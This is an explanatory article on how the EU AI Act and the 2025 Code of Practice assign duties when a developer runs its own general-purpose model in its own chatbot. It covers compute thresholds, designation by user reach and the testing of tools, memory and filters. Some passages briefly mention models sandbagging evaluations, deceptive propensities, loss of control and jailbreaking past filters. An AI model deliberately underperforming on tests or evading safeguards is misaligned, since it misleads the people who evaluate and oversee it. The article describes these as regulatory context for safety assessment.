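# When an AI developer's own products fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

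## Models, systems and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places different duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and suppliers of AI systems, such as finished chatbots. Many developers supply both, for example by training a language model and selling a chatbot that runs on it. If the model is among the most advanced, the developer must assess systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights in the EU. But the chatbot may be able to search the web, run code and remember past conversations, which the model cannot do on its own. This raises the question of whether the developer must assess the model or the chatbot.

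### Where the model ends

The Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but not AI models as such. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further components are added. The recital's only example of such a component is a user interface.

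Because "significant generality" is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative criterion. A model meets it if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Computation alone is not enough, so a model that took ten times as much to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition.

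A single request shows which parts of a chatbot are model and which are not. A user asks for a Friday train to Lyon, in the kind of seat she booked last time. Software around the model first fetches a note about the earlier booking from the chatbot's memory, which is typically a database outside the model. The software adds the note to the user's message and puts a system prompt, a standing text with the company's instructions, in front of both. The model takes this combined text as input and produces a request for a timetable search. It cannot run the search itself, so the software calls a tool, a piece of code connected to the rail operator's site, and returns the results to the model, which writes an answer. A filter, often a separate and smaller model, checks the answer for forbidden content, and the interface displays it. Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for the software that plans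 steps, calls tools and returns their results.

The model in this story is the trained network, which consists of its parameters (the numbers set during training) and the computation that uses them. The company added everything else.

Training makes it harder to separate the model from the system. If the company trains the model further to call search tools well or refuse dangerous requests, those behaviours are stored in the parameters and belong to the model, while a filter that blocks the same dangerous requests belongs to the system. The European Commission also interprets "model" broadly. Whatever the provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, counts as further development of the same model, even if the provider markets the result under a new name. Although tools are not part of the model, the Commission strongly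 advises a provider that disputes its model's classification to report the model's "expected tool use", because that may bear on what the model can do.

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that runs on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. An all-round chatbot fits that definition, but a program that only sorts invoices probably does not, even if it runs on the same model. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks by acting on their surroundings. The European Commission explains on its questions-and-answers page that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, because it usually has some kind of interface, is also an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems can therefore both apply to it.

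The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The company with the chatbot is therefore the provider of both the model and the system. It is also a "downstream provider" under Article 3(68), which covers anyone who builds a model into a system, including where the model is "provided by themselves and vertically integrated". Its chatbot is an integrated product, meaning an AI system in which a provider uses its own general-purpose model. Under recital 97, the duties for the model continue to apply alongside those for the system.

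### What a provider owes

The Act's rules for AI systems place fairly light duties on the provider of an ordinary chatbot. Under Article 50, the provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark generated content in a form that machines can detect. High-risk systems, which include some used in employment or law enforcement, are subject to heavier requirements, and certain manipulative practices are illegal for any system. The duty to assess systemic risk is instead in Chapter V, which covers models.

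That chapter has two tiers of duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* contains the duties of every model provider, and Article 55 adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk. The table follows the wording now in force, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

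| Duty | Provision | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training, its testing and its evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities on request | Article 53(1)(a) | Every model provider, with an exemption for open-source models |
| Inform companies that want to build on the model about its capabilities and limitations | Article 53(1)(b) | Every model provider, with the same exemption |
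| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs | Article 53(1)(c) | Every model provider |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Every model provider |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Article 54 | Providers from outside the EU, with the open-source exemption |
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Article 55(1)(a) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
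| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | Article 55(1)(b) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk |

The open-source exemption falls away once a model presents systemic risk.

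The dispute over chatbots arises because the first two points of Article 55(1) support different answers. Point (a) concerns testing "of the model", while point (b) covers risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. Most people use one through a chatbot or an app, and a programmer who calls one over the internet usually builds it into other software. A risk that stems from use therefore nearly always arises in a system.

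The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also involves both the model and the products that use it. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but its impact on the EU market may be due to the models' "reach", which depends on products. A model in a chatbot with a hundred million users has far more reach than the same model in a laboratory.

The text allows three readings. On the model-only reading, the provider assesses the model and not the product built on it. Point (a) supports this reading, and so does the lack of any mention of AI systems in Article 55. On the in-context reading, the provider still assesses the model but must consider how it behaves in the systems it will foreseeably become part of. The word "use" is the best argument for this reading. On the whole-product reading, the provider must assess the integrated product itself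 for systemic risk, including its memory, filters and user base. The word "reach" gives this reading some support, but the lack of any mention of systems in Article 55 is a real difficulty for it, especially as the drafters did mention integration in Article 54. That article requires a provider's EU representative to cooperate with the authorities on the model "including when the model is integrated into AI systems".

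The Commission's treatment of serious incidents is hard to reconcile with the model-only reading. Article 3 defines a serious incident only for AI systems: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's Guidelines apply this list to models and count any model malfunction that leads to such an event "directly or indirectly". Harm to a person through a chatbot can therefore count as a serious incident involving the model. The Commission also expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously, from the pre-training run for as long as the model is on the market and in use.

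### The presumption above 10²⁵ operations

All of this applies only if the model has systemic risk in the legal sense. It does if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive in that designation. Capability is difficult to measure before a model exists, so *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amendment that brings model and product under one supervisor, did not change this threshold.

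Training computation typically grows in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵.

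According to the European Commission, providers calculating "cumulative" computation must add to the main training run any later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public, including data they discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Evaluations and red-teaming do not count, because they add nothing to the model's capabilities. Training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one does not count either. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

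Product features add little to this sum. Training a model to use a browser increases it. Connecting a finished model to a browser or giving it a memory store adds nothing because no training is involved, even though these changes can make a chatbot much more capable.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may know this before training starts, since companies plan runs of this size well ahead. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of evidence, and its duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. A company cannot get its model out of the class by pointing to the filters in its chatbot, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. The safeguards count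 later, towards the mitigation that Article 55 requires. Expected tool use, however, can already help to show at this stage that a model is highly capable.

### Which text binds, and since when

The documents that bear on the chatbot question differ in legal force. The articles of the Act rank highest and bind providers directly. The recitals come next. Under settled case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union, they help to interpret the articles but are not binding and cannot override them. This matters because the express rule on a company's own model in its own product is in recital 97, not in an article.

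The Guidelines of 18 July 2025 do not bind providers, but they matter considerably in practice. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, and no other authority can enforce the duties in Chapter V. A company may follow another reading, but it risks having to defend that reading against the Commission.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is a voluntary document by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how a company can meet the duties in Article 55, while the Guidelines cover who has which duties. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission will concentrate on whether the company keeps its commitments, and may reduce a fine in light of them. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's,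 and can expect more requests for information. Complying with European harmonised standards creates a legal presumption of compliance, which signing the Code does not, and the Code is a stopgap until those standards exist. If the standards come late or fall short, the Commission may instead adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption under Article 41.

Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and it could reject the Commission's view of what a model is or what "use" covers.

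The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith during that year even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

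Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version from the same provider and the same pre-training run as one model, so, as it points out, this grace period may still cover a release that comes out today under a new name. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, since the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

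## A chatbot launched with the provider's own model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens of text. It does not sell access to the model or publish a copy of it. People can use the model only through the company's own chatbot, which is free and runs in a web browser. When the company launches the chatbot in the EU, it places both the chatbot and the model on the market under the Act.

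### How the model reaches the market

The model is general-purpose because it writes text and its training compute was well above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 8 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model runs in only one product, but under Article 3(63) it is enough that a model "can be integrated" into a variety of systems, which depends on what the model can do.

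The company developed the model, so it is the model's provider if it also places the model on the market. Placing on the market means a first supply "for distribution or use" in the EU. A person who types into the chatbot is using the model, even though the company keeps it on its own servers and has never given anyone a copy. Recital 97 also lists application programming interfaces (APIs) among the ordinary ways to place a model on the market. An API lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers, so a provider can supply a model without giving up its parameters.

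Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). The duties for models then apply on top of those for systems. The European Commission repeats this rule in paragraph 56 of the Guidelines, and paragraph 53 gives nine examples of placing a model on the market, including a model inside a chatbot with a web interface.

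A company could contest this because the rule appears expressly only in a recital. The argument looks weak, because the recital doesn't contradict any article. The recital also fits the words "supply for use", and Article 3(68) provides for companies that build their own models into their own systems.

Most of the model duties start when the chatbot first becomes available in the EU. If the company launches in the United States in March and admits EU users in September, those duties start in September. This is true wherever the company is based, but a company outside the EU must appoint its EU representative before the EU launch.

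Article 53(1)(b) fits this company badly because it requires information for companies that want to build on the model, and only the company's own team is doing so. The Commission nevertheless expects a provider to draw up this documentation for every model on the market and keep it current. The open-source exemption would not help, since it requires public parameters. It also requires that the provider make no money from access to the model, and the Commission considers this condition broken if the provider hosts the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements.

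The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to be unchanged since July 2025. In May 2026 their download page still had the original date, offered the text in all 24 official languages and listed no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 28 April and 18 July 2026. But the contents it describes, including the 10²³ criterion, match the 2025 text, which was published on 18 July 2025. The 2026 dates probably come from a reposted page and an error in the year.

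### Other ways to launch

The result is the same for a mobile app. Paragraph 53 lists a model in an app that people in the EU can get from an app store. The Commission's view is that a developer who uploads a model to an online repository remains its provider. The same logic should hold for an app store, so the store would not become the model's provider.

A company can place a given model on the market only once, because the definition refers to the first supply. If the company opens an API to EU customers in May 2025 and launches the chatbot in October 2026, it placed the model on the market in May 2025. The chatbot launch adds the duties for systems but does not change the model's grace period, which lasts until 2 August 2027. A competitor that launches a similar chatbot on the same day with a newly trained model must meet the model duties at once. The first company would also have to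 do so if its chatbot ran on a model from a new pre-training run.

**A model from another company.** Here the duties usually fall on two companies. If a supplier makes its model available to the chatbot company in the EU, the supplier is the provider of the model and the chatbot company is the provider of the system. Paragraphs 58 and 59 cover models supplied outside the EU. Suppose an American supplier licenses a model to a Canadian company, which builds a chatbot and launches it in France. The model enters the EU market with the chatbot, and the American supplier is still the model's provider, even though the Canadian company brought it to France.

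The supplier can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems intended for the EU. If the Canadian company launches in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model. It would have to publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy for a model it did not train. It could hardly do this properly without help from the supplier, which has tried to stay out of the EU. The Commission's reason for the rule is that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, so some company has to be responsible for each one.

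Under the Commission's test, the chatbot company can also become a model provider if it changes the model in a way that significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model trained with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chatbot company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. In this example, the limit would be more than thirty times lower. Connecting the model to tools or a memory store does not count towards this limit either.

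A company that only buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a model provider. The European Commission gives this example and adds that the company does not need to check whether the model complies with the Act.

**A sister company in the same group.** One subsidiary may train the model while another runs the chatbot under its own name. The Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person or other body, so the two subsidiaries can each be a provider. If the first developed the model on its own account and supplied it to the second, the rule for outside suppliers applies, and each has its own duties. If the first trained the model on behalf of the second, the second "has" the model developed under Article 3(3) and is the provider of both model and chatbot. Recital 97 then applies to it as it does to a single company.

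Which of these is right depends on who had authority over the training. The Commission decides that case by case, taking contracts into account among other factors. A group can therefore influence which subsidiary is responsible through its internal agreements. It cannot avoid the model duties altogether, because the model reaches the EU market with the chatbot in either arrangement.

### A model used only inside the company

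If the company never launches the chatbot and only its own staff use it, recital 97's rule on own products could still apply, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service under Article 3(11). But the recital exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

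A chatbot that summarises meeting minutes for staff probably meets both conditions. One that screens job applicants does not, because it affects their rights. A chatbot that an insurer's staff rely on to handle every claim also fails, because it is essential to a service for customers, even though they never see it.

Paragraph 53 of the Guidelines gives examples of models that count as being on the market. The last is a model that a company uses for its own internal work, if that work is essential to a product or service it supplies to others or affects people's rights in the EU. For an ordinary model, this example is consistent with the recital.

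They fit less well for a model with systemic risk. Right after the exception, the recital adds that these models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In an early Q&A, published while experts were still drafting the Code, the European Commission treated this as a third condition, so that a company can use the exception only if its model has no systemic risk. On that view, a company has the model duties even if its chatbot only summarises minutes, provided the chatbot runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Paragraph 53 does not mention this case. The Commission's later FAQ could still cover it, because under that FAQ internal use counts as placing on the market "at least" in the two situations that paragraph 53 describes.

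A developer could still argue that using a model internally does not trigger the model duties. Recital 97 also ties these duties to placing on the market, and the definition in Article 3 requires supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Using a model to summarise the developer's own minutes hardly meets that definition. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could claim that this covers an unreleased model that helps to design the next one. The claim is weaker if the same model also maintains the software of a chatbot that the developer already sells, because that work may be essential for a product. A developer that wants to be safe would treat an advanced model as covered as soon as staff use it for regular business.

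### How a popular chatbot can change the model's class

The company trained its model with about a third of the computation at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The Act therefore does not classify the model as having systemic risk by default, and Article 55 does not apply. But the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, several of which concern the product more than the training.

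Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four criteria as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training, and the model's kinds of input and output. Point (e) concerns the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and its access to tools. The company typically connects these tools when it builds the chatbot. The Commission confirmed the link between the product and the model's classification when it wrote in its early questions and answers that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

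The last two criteria are about users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the wording of both. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure.

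Röttger and colleagues propose a way to count a model's users. They define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. A person who reads an article written by the model does not count, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model. The companies that run interfaces and APIs would report each month how many users sent a given model more than a set number of requests. The enforcement authority would then add up the figures across all products that use the model. The proposal does not bind the Commission, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

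Suppose the company's chatbot has become popular, and the company has also opened an API. In one month the model has the following users in the EU, not counting those who only tried it once or twice:

- 9 million registered users of the chatbot
- 1.2 million internet addresses from which people used the chatbot without registering
- 3,000 API customers
- 2 million users of a travel app, built by one of those API customers

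The model's reach, calculated by the method of Röttger and colleagues, is 9,000,000 + 1,200,000 + 3,000 + 2,000,000 ≈ 12.2 million. Someone who uses both the chatbot and the travel app counts twice, which the researchers accept as a small error. If the authority relied only on the company's own figures, it would count the travel app as a single API customer and miss about 2 million people. According to the study, surveys would not solve the problem, because Chapter V applies to models and most people know only the chatbot's name, not the model behind it.

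Suppose also that 14,000 businesses in the EU have registered for the chatbot. That is more than 10,000, so the Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market. This presumption concerns only point (f) and does not by itself classify the model as having systemic risk. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, and the Commission may designate a model but does not have to. Röttger and colleagues suggest considering reach only for the most widely used models, perhaps those with millions of users. The model in this example would qualify on that measure too.

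Under *Article 52*, the European Commission can start this procedure on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel. If it informs the company of a designation on 1 March 2027, the duties in Article 55 apply from that day. The company can ask for a reassessment from 1 September 2027, and it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A large fall in the number of business users might be one. The Commission can designate a model even if the company has not trained it further since launch.

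Designating a model on reach alone faces a serious legal objection. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission relies on this definition in the Guidelines, where it accepts that a provider above the 10²⁵ threshold can show that its model poses no systemic risk if the model lacks such capabilities. A company with a popular but mediocre model could use the same reasoning against a designation. But Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", and the drafters would have had little reason to include user numbers in Annex XIII if only capabilities mattered. The Commission also maintains that it can designate a model under Annex XIII after accepting a provider's arguments about the threshold.

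Röttger and colleagues think counting reach is legally feasible, but they worry mainly about bias, which is a different risk from those posed by the most capable models. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question does little harm in one conversation but may shift public opinion over millions of them. They do not expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, but they think harms from this kind of bias are almost certainly happening already. The Commission could defend a designation more easily if it could also show that the chatbot's tools or autonomy make the model unusually capable.

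### Duties for the chatbot and duties for the model

The table shows the company's obligations for the model and the chatbot after launch. The dates for systems reflect the 2026 amendment, as Mayer Brown summarises it.

| Duty | Attaches to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Chatbot | 2 February 2025; for the new ban on sexual deepfakes, 2 December 2026 |
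| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content in machine-readable form (Article 50(2)) | Chatbot | 2 December 2026 at the latest |
| Meet the high-risk requirements, if the chatbot's intended purpose includes a listed high-risk use (Chapter III) | Chatbot | 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; EU representative if the company is outside the EU (Articles 53 and 54) | Model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 if the model was already on the market |
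| Evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity (Article 55) | Model, if it has systemic risk | As above, or from designation if later |

The transparency duty is broader if the chatbot can act for its users. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's 20 July 2026 guidelines on Article 50 require an AI agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A chatbot that phones a restaurant to book a table should tell the person who answers both things. If an agent is reasonably likely, but not certain, to deal with people, the provider must design it to disclose itself by default.

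The high-risk rules may be the heaviest burden on the chatbot as a system. Whether they apply depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An all-round chatbot has no single purpose, and the Commission addressed such products in draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Under the draft, if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk.

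That could affect many chatbots. On this view, a company that advertises its chatbot as a helper for any task at work has included ranking job applicants in the chatbot's purpose, and the draft treats that use as high-risk. The company can avoid this classification by ruling out such uses, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough if its advertisements show a manager sorting CVs with the chatbot, because advertisements also help define its purpose. The Commission may still change the draft, and the requirements for these uses do not apply until December 2027.

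A provider can keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class by limiting the purposes it offers the chatbot for. Those limits don't affect the model's class, which depends on the model's capabilities and impact. A company that forbids users to rank job applicants with its chatbot must still document the model and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk.

### What must the company assess?

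Recital 97 and the Guidelines make clear that the model duties apply to the company that launches the chatbot, but they do not specify what it must examine to meet Article 55. If the company gives its chatbot a memory, it must still assess systemic risk, but these rules do not establish that its tests must include the memory. The recital refers only to "the obligations in this Regulation for models", which is compatible with the model-only, in-context and whole-product readings.

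The Commission's early questions and answers give some support to the model-only reading, because the Commission wrote that the rules for general-purpose models "apply to the model itself", whatever its eventual use. But in the same document it named scaffolding as a way for less advanced models to pose systemic risk, and Annex XIII includes tools and users among the criteria for designation. It would be strange if the Commission could designate a model because of what it does in a chatbot, and the provider could then leave the chatbot out of the assessment. The Commission left the matter open, describing which measures belong at the model layer and which at the system layer as "an important question underlying the Code of Practice", which experts were still drafting at the time.

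## What the 2025 Code of Practice says about the system around the model

In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues kept the model as the thing a company assesses. But a company that follows the chapter must study its model with the tools, software and users the model is likely to have.

Two imaginary signatories illustrate what this means for an integrated product. Each has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the models are equally capable. One, the API company, only sells access to its model, and its customers build the products. The other, the chatbot company, offers its model only in its own chatbot, which can browse the web, run code and remember past conversations, and has a filter for dangerous answers.

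Only one provision of the chapter, in Measure 3.5, sets an express rule for a company's own products. The others apply to both the chatbot company and the API company. But many of them cover only what a company knows or can foresee, and the chatbot company knows far more about its chatbot than the API company knows about its customers' products. So in practice, the chatbot company has more to do under almost every provision that mentions the surrounding system.

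### Which versions count as the model

Recital (b) of the chapter states that the chapter is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The next sentence qualifies this by adding that assessment and mitigation should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software into which someone may integrate the model, and the computing resources available at inference time, when the model responds to requests.

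According to the recital, these things matter because they affect what the model does in the world, for instance by changing how well safeguards work. A filter that reads only the chatbot's final answer will miss a harmful message that the model sends through an email tool. Computing resources matter because a model that can reason for longer, or attempt a problem a thousand times, may solve problems that it otherwise could not, even though its parameters stay the same.

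The glossary includes some of this in the meaning of "model". Two copies of a model that differ only in their fine-tuning, safeguards or the tools they can use count as versions of one model. Suppose the chatbot company offers a free chatbot without the browser and a paid one with it, and keeps an unfiltered copy of each for testing. It has four versions of one model, even if all four have the same parameters.

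When the chapter discusses risk assessment, "the model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. The chatbot company therefore can't test only the model without a browser and leave out the version its paying customers use. The API company must also cover the versions it offers, including any with tools it hosts. If a customer connects a browser, the API company mostly has to foresee that use.

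The Code's glossary cannot make a whole chatbot a general-purpose AI model. Access to a browser distinguishes one version of a model from another, but the browser itself does not become part of the model. Where Article 3 of the Act defines a term, that definition also prevails over the glossary.

### Risk sources and tests before launch

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Every signatory must consider at least these four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

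To identify risks, a signatory works from a list of possible sources, including capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. Appendix 1.3.3 adds affordances and context. Many of its entries describe features of a product, such as access to tools and other AI systems, the amount of computing power, the degree of human oversight, and the number of users. That number expressly includes the end users of AI systems that contain the model.

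The chatbot company's risk assessment therefore depends partly on its own ordinary product decisions, such as whether the chatbot can send emails, whether a user must approve a payment, and how many people get the new version. The API company leaves most of these decisions to its customers and has to estimate their effects from outside. As in the earlier travel app example, it may not even know how many people use the model. Under the Code, companies consider tools and user numbers when deciding how serious each risk is. The Commission also considers them under Annex XIII when deciding whether a model has systemic risk at all.

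Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test a model, meaning technical work to bring out the full range of what the model can do. Without it, a test can understate the danger, either because the evaluators gave the model poor tools or because the model deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. To avoid this, signatories can adjust the computing resources, scaffolding and tools in a test, fine-tune the model, or improve the prompts.

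At a minimum, the evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario under study. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving the model "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To judge expected use, the company looks at integrations planned or under consideration for the model. It also looks at integrations of similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

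Suppose both companies want to know whether their models can break into a corporate network. The chatbot company has planned its browser and code tool for months, so its evaluators must give the model equivalent tools, even if the chatbot isn't finished. The API company must also test with agent tools, even if it plans no product of its own, because it probably knows that competitors' models run in coding agents and can't rule out that a customer will build one with its model.

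The word "equivalent" lets the chatbot company use a test set-up instead of the real chatbot. Testing only the real chatbot might not be enough. If one of the company's scenarios is that criminals steal the model and run it with better scaffolding and no filter, the evaluators have to match that set-up. Testing the chatbot with its filter on and a limit on messages per hour would greatly understate the risk.

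The chapter also requires external validity, meaning test results must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world. The chatbot company can compare its test set-up with the chatbot component by component, but the API company can do that only for the customer products it has been able to examine.

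The chatbot's filter may need its own test. Measure 5.1 lists filtering of inputs and outputs among the possible safety mitigations. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company relies on a mitigation to find a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation, including against jailbreaking, where users try to trick the model past its safeguards. If the chatbot company relies on its filter in this way, it must run such tests on the filter, even though the filter is not part of the model. The API company must do the same for a filter on its API, and it would struggle to rely on a customer's filter it has never seen.

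### Where memory fits

The chapter uses the word "memory" only in Appendix 4.2, where it refers to the computer memory that holds a model's parameters, which companies must protect from theft. It never mentions a chatbot's memory. The word "scaffolding" appears only in the rules on elicitation.

This does not exempt memory, because the lists are open. Appendix 1.3.3 describes its risk sources as non-exhaustive, and scaffolding and tool access are only examples of what evaluators must match. But the provisions that cover a memory depend on how the company builds it:

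- If the model searches its notes by calling a tool, the memory counts as access to a tool. It is then a listed risk source and can distinguish one version of the model from another.
- If separate software selects the notes and adds them to the user's message, as in the earlier example of the train to Lyon, the memory fits better under "other software" in recital (b) and under expected use in Appendix 3.2.
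- If the software loads the notes before the conversation starts, they arguably belong to the system prompt. The glossary defines this to include "contextual information provided to a model before a user interaction begins".

That last possibility would require signatories to give the AI Office the private notes of millions of users, because they must give it their system prompt. They can hardly be expected to do that. They must supply the prompt as part of explaining how they intend the model to operate, so the standing instructions and a description of how the notes are added should be enough.

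Memory is especially relevant to harmful manipulation. The chapter's description of this risk refers to personalised targeting, "particularly through multi-turn interactions". A chatbot that has learned a user's fears and loyalties over six months has more information it could use to manipulate them than one with no memory of them. If the chatbot company tests persuasion only in new conversations with an empty memory, it will struggle to show that the test matches expected use. It could argue that memory makes no material difference to the result, but it would need evidence. The API company faces this problem only to the extent that it can foresee customers adding a memory.

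### What the AI Office can see

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, although the AI Office may allow a short delay. The signatory must also keep more detailed records and supply them on request. Several items in the report and records concern the system around the model, and the table shows how they differ for the two companies.

| Item | API company | Chatbot company |
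|---|---|---|
| System prompt (Measure 7.1) | Only the standing instructions that it adds itself | The chatbot's standing instructions |
| How people have used the model and are expected to use it (Measure 7.1) | What it knows of its customers' products | Its plans for the chatbot and, after launch, its data on use |
| Assumptions and uncertainties about use and integration (Measure 7.3) | Which products customers may build and which tools they may add | Mainly what users will do with a product whose design it knows |
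| Risk with safeguards in place, compared with the model fully elicited (Measure 7.3) | Safeguards in the model and on the API | The same for the chatbot, including its filter and any approval steps |
| Detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems (Measure 10.1, on request) | Whatever it has learned from customers | How model, memory, browser and filter feed into one another |

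The comparison in the fourth row shows how much a company depends on its product's safeguards. Suppose the chatbot company's model, with good tools and no filter, completes 60 per cent of the steps in a simulated cyberattack, but only 5 per cent with the filter on. If the company reported only the 5 per cent, the AI Office would not know that safety depended almost entirely on the filter, and if it reported only the 60 per cent, the Office would overestimate the danger from the chatbot in normal use. The company also has to allow a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, in case users find a way around the filter.

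Measure 10.1 requires the description of integration only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This limit helps the API company, whose customers may treat their designs as trade secrets, but not the chatbot company, which designed the integration itself. Both companies must keep the records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

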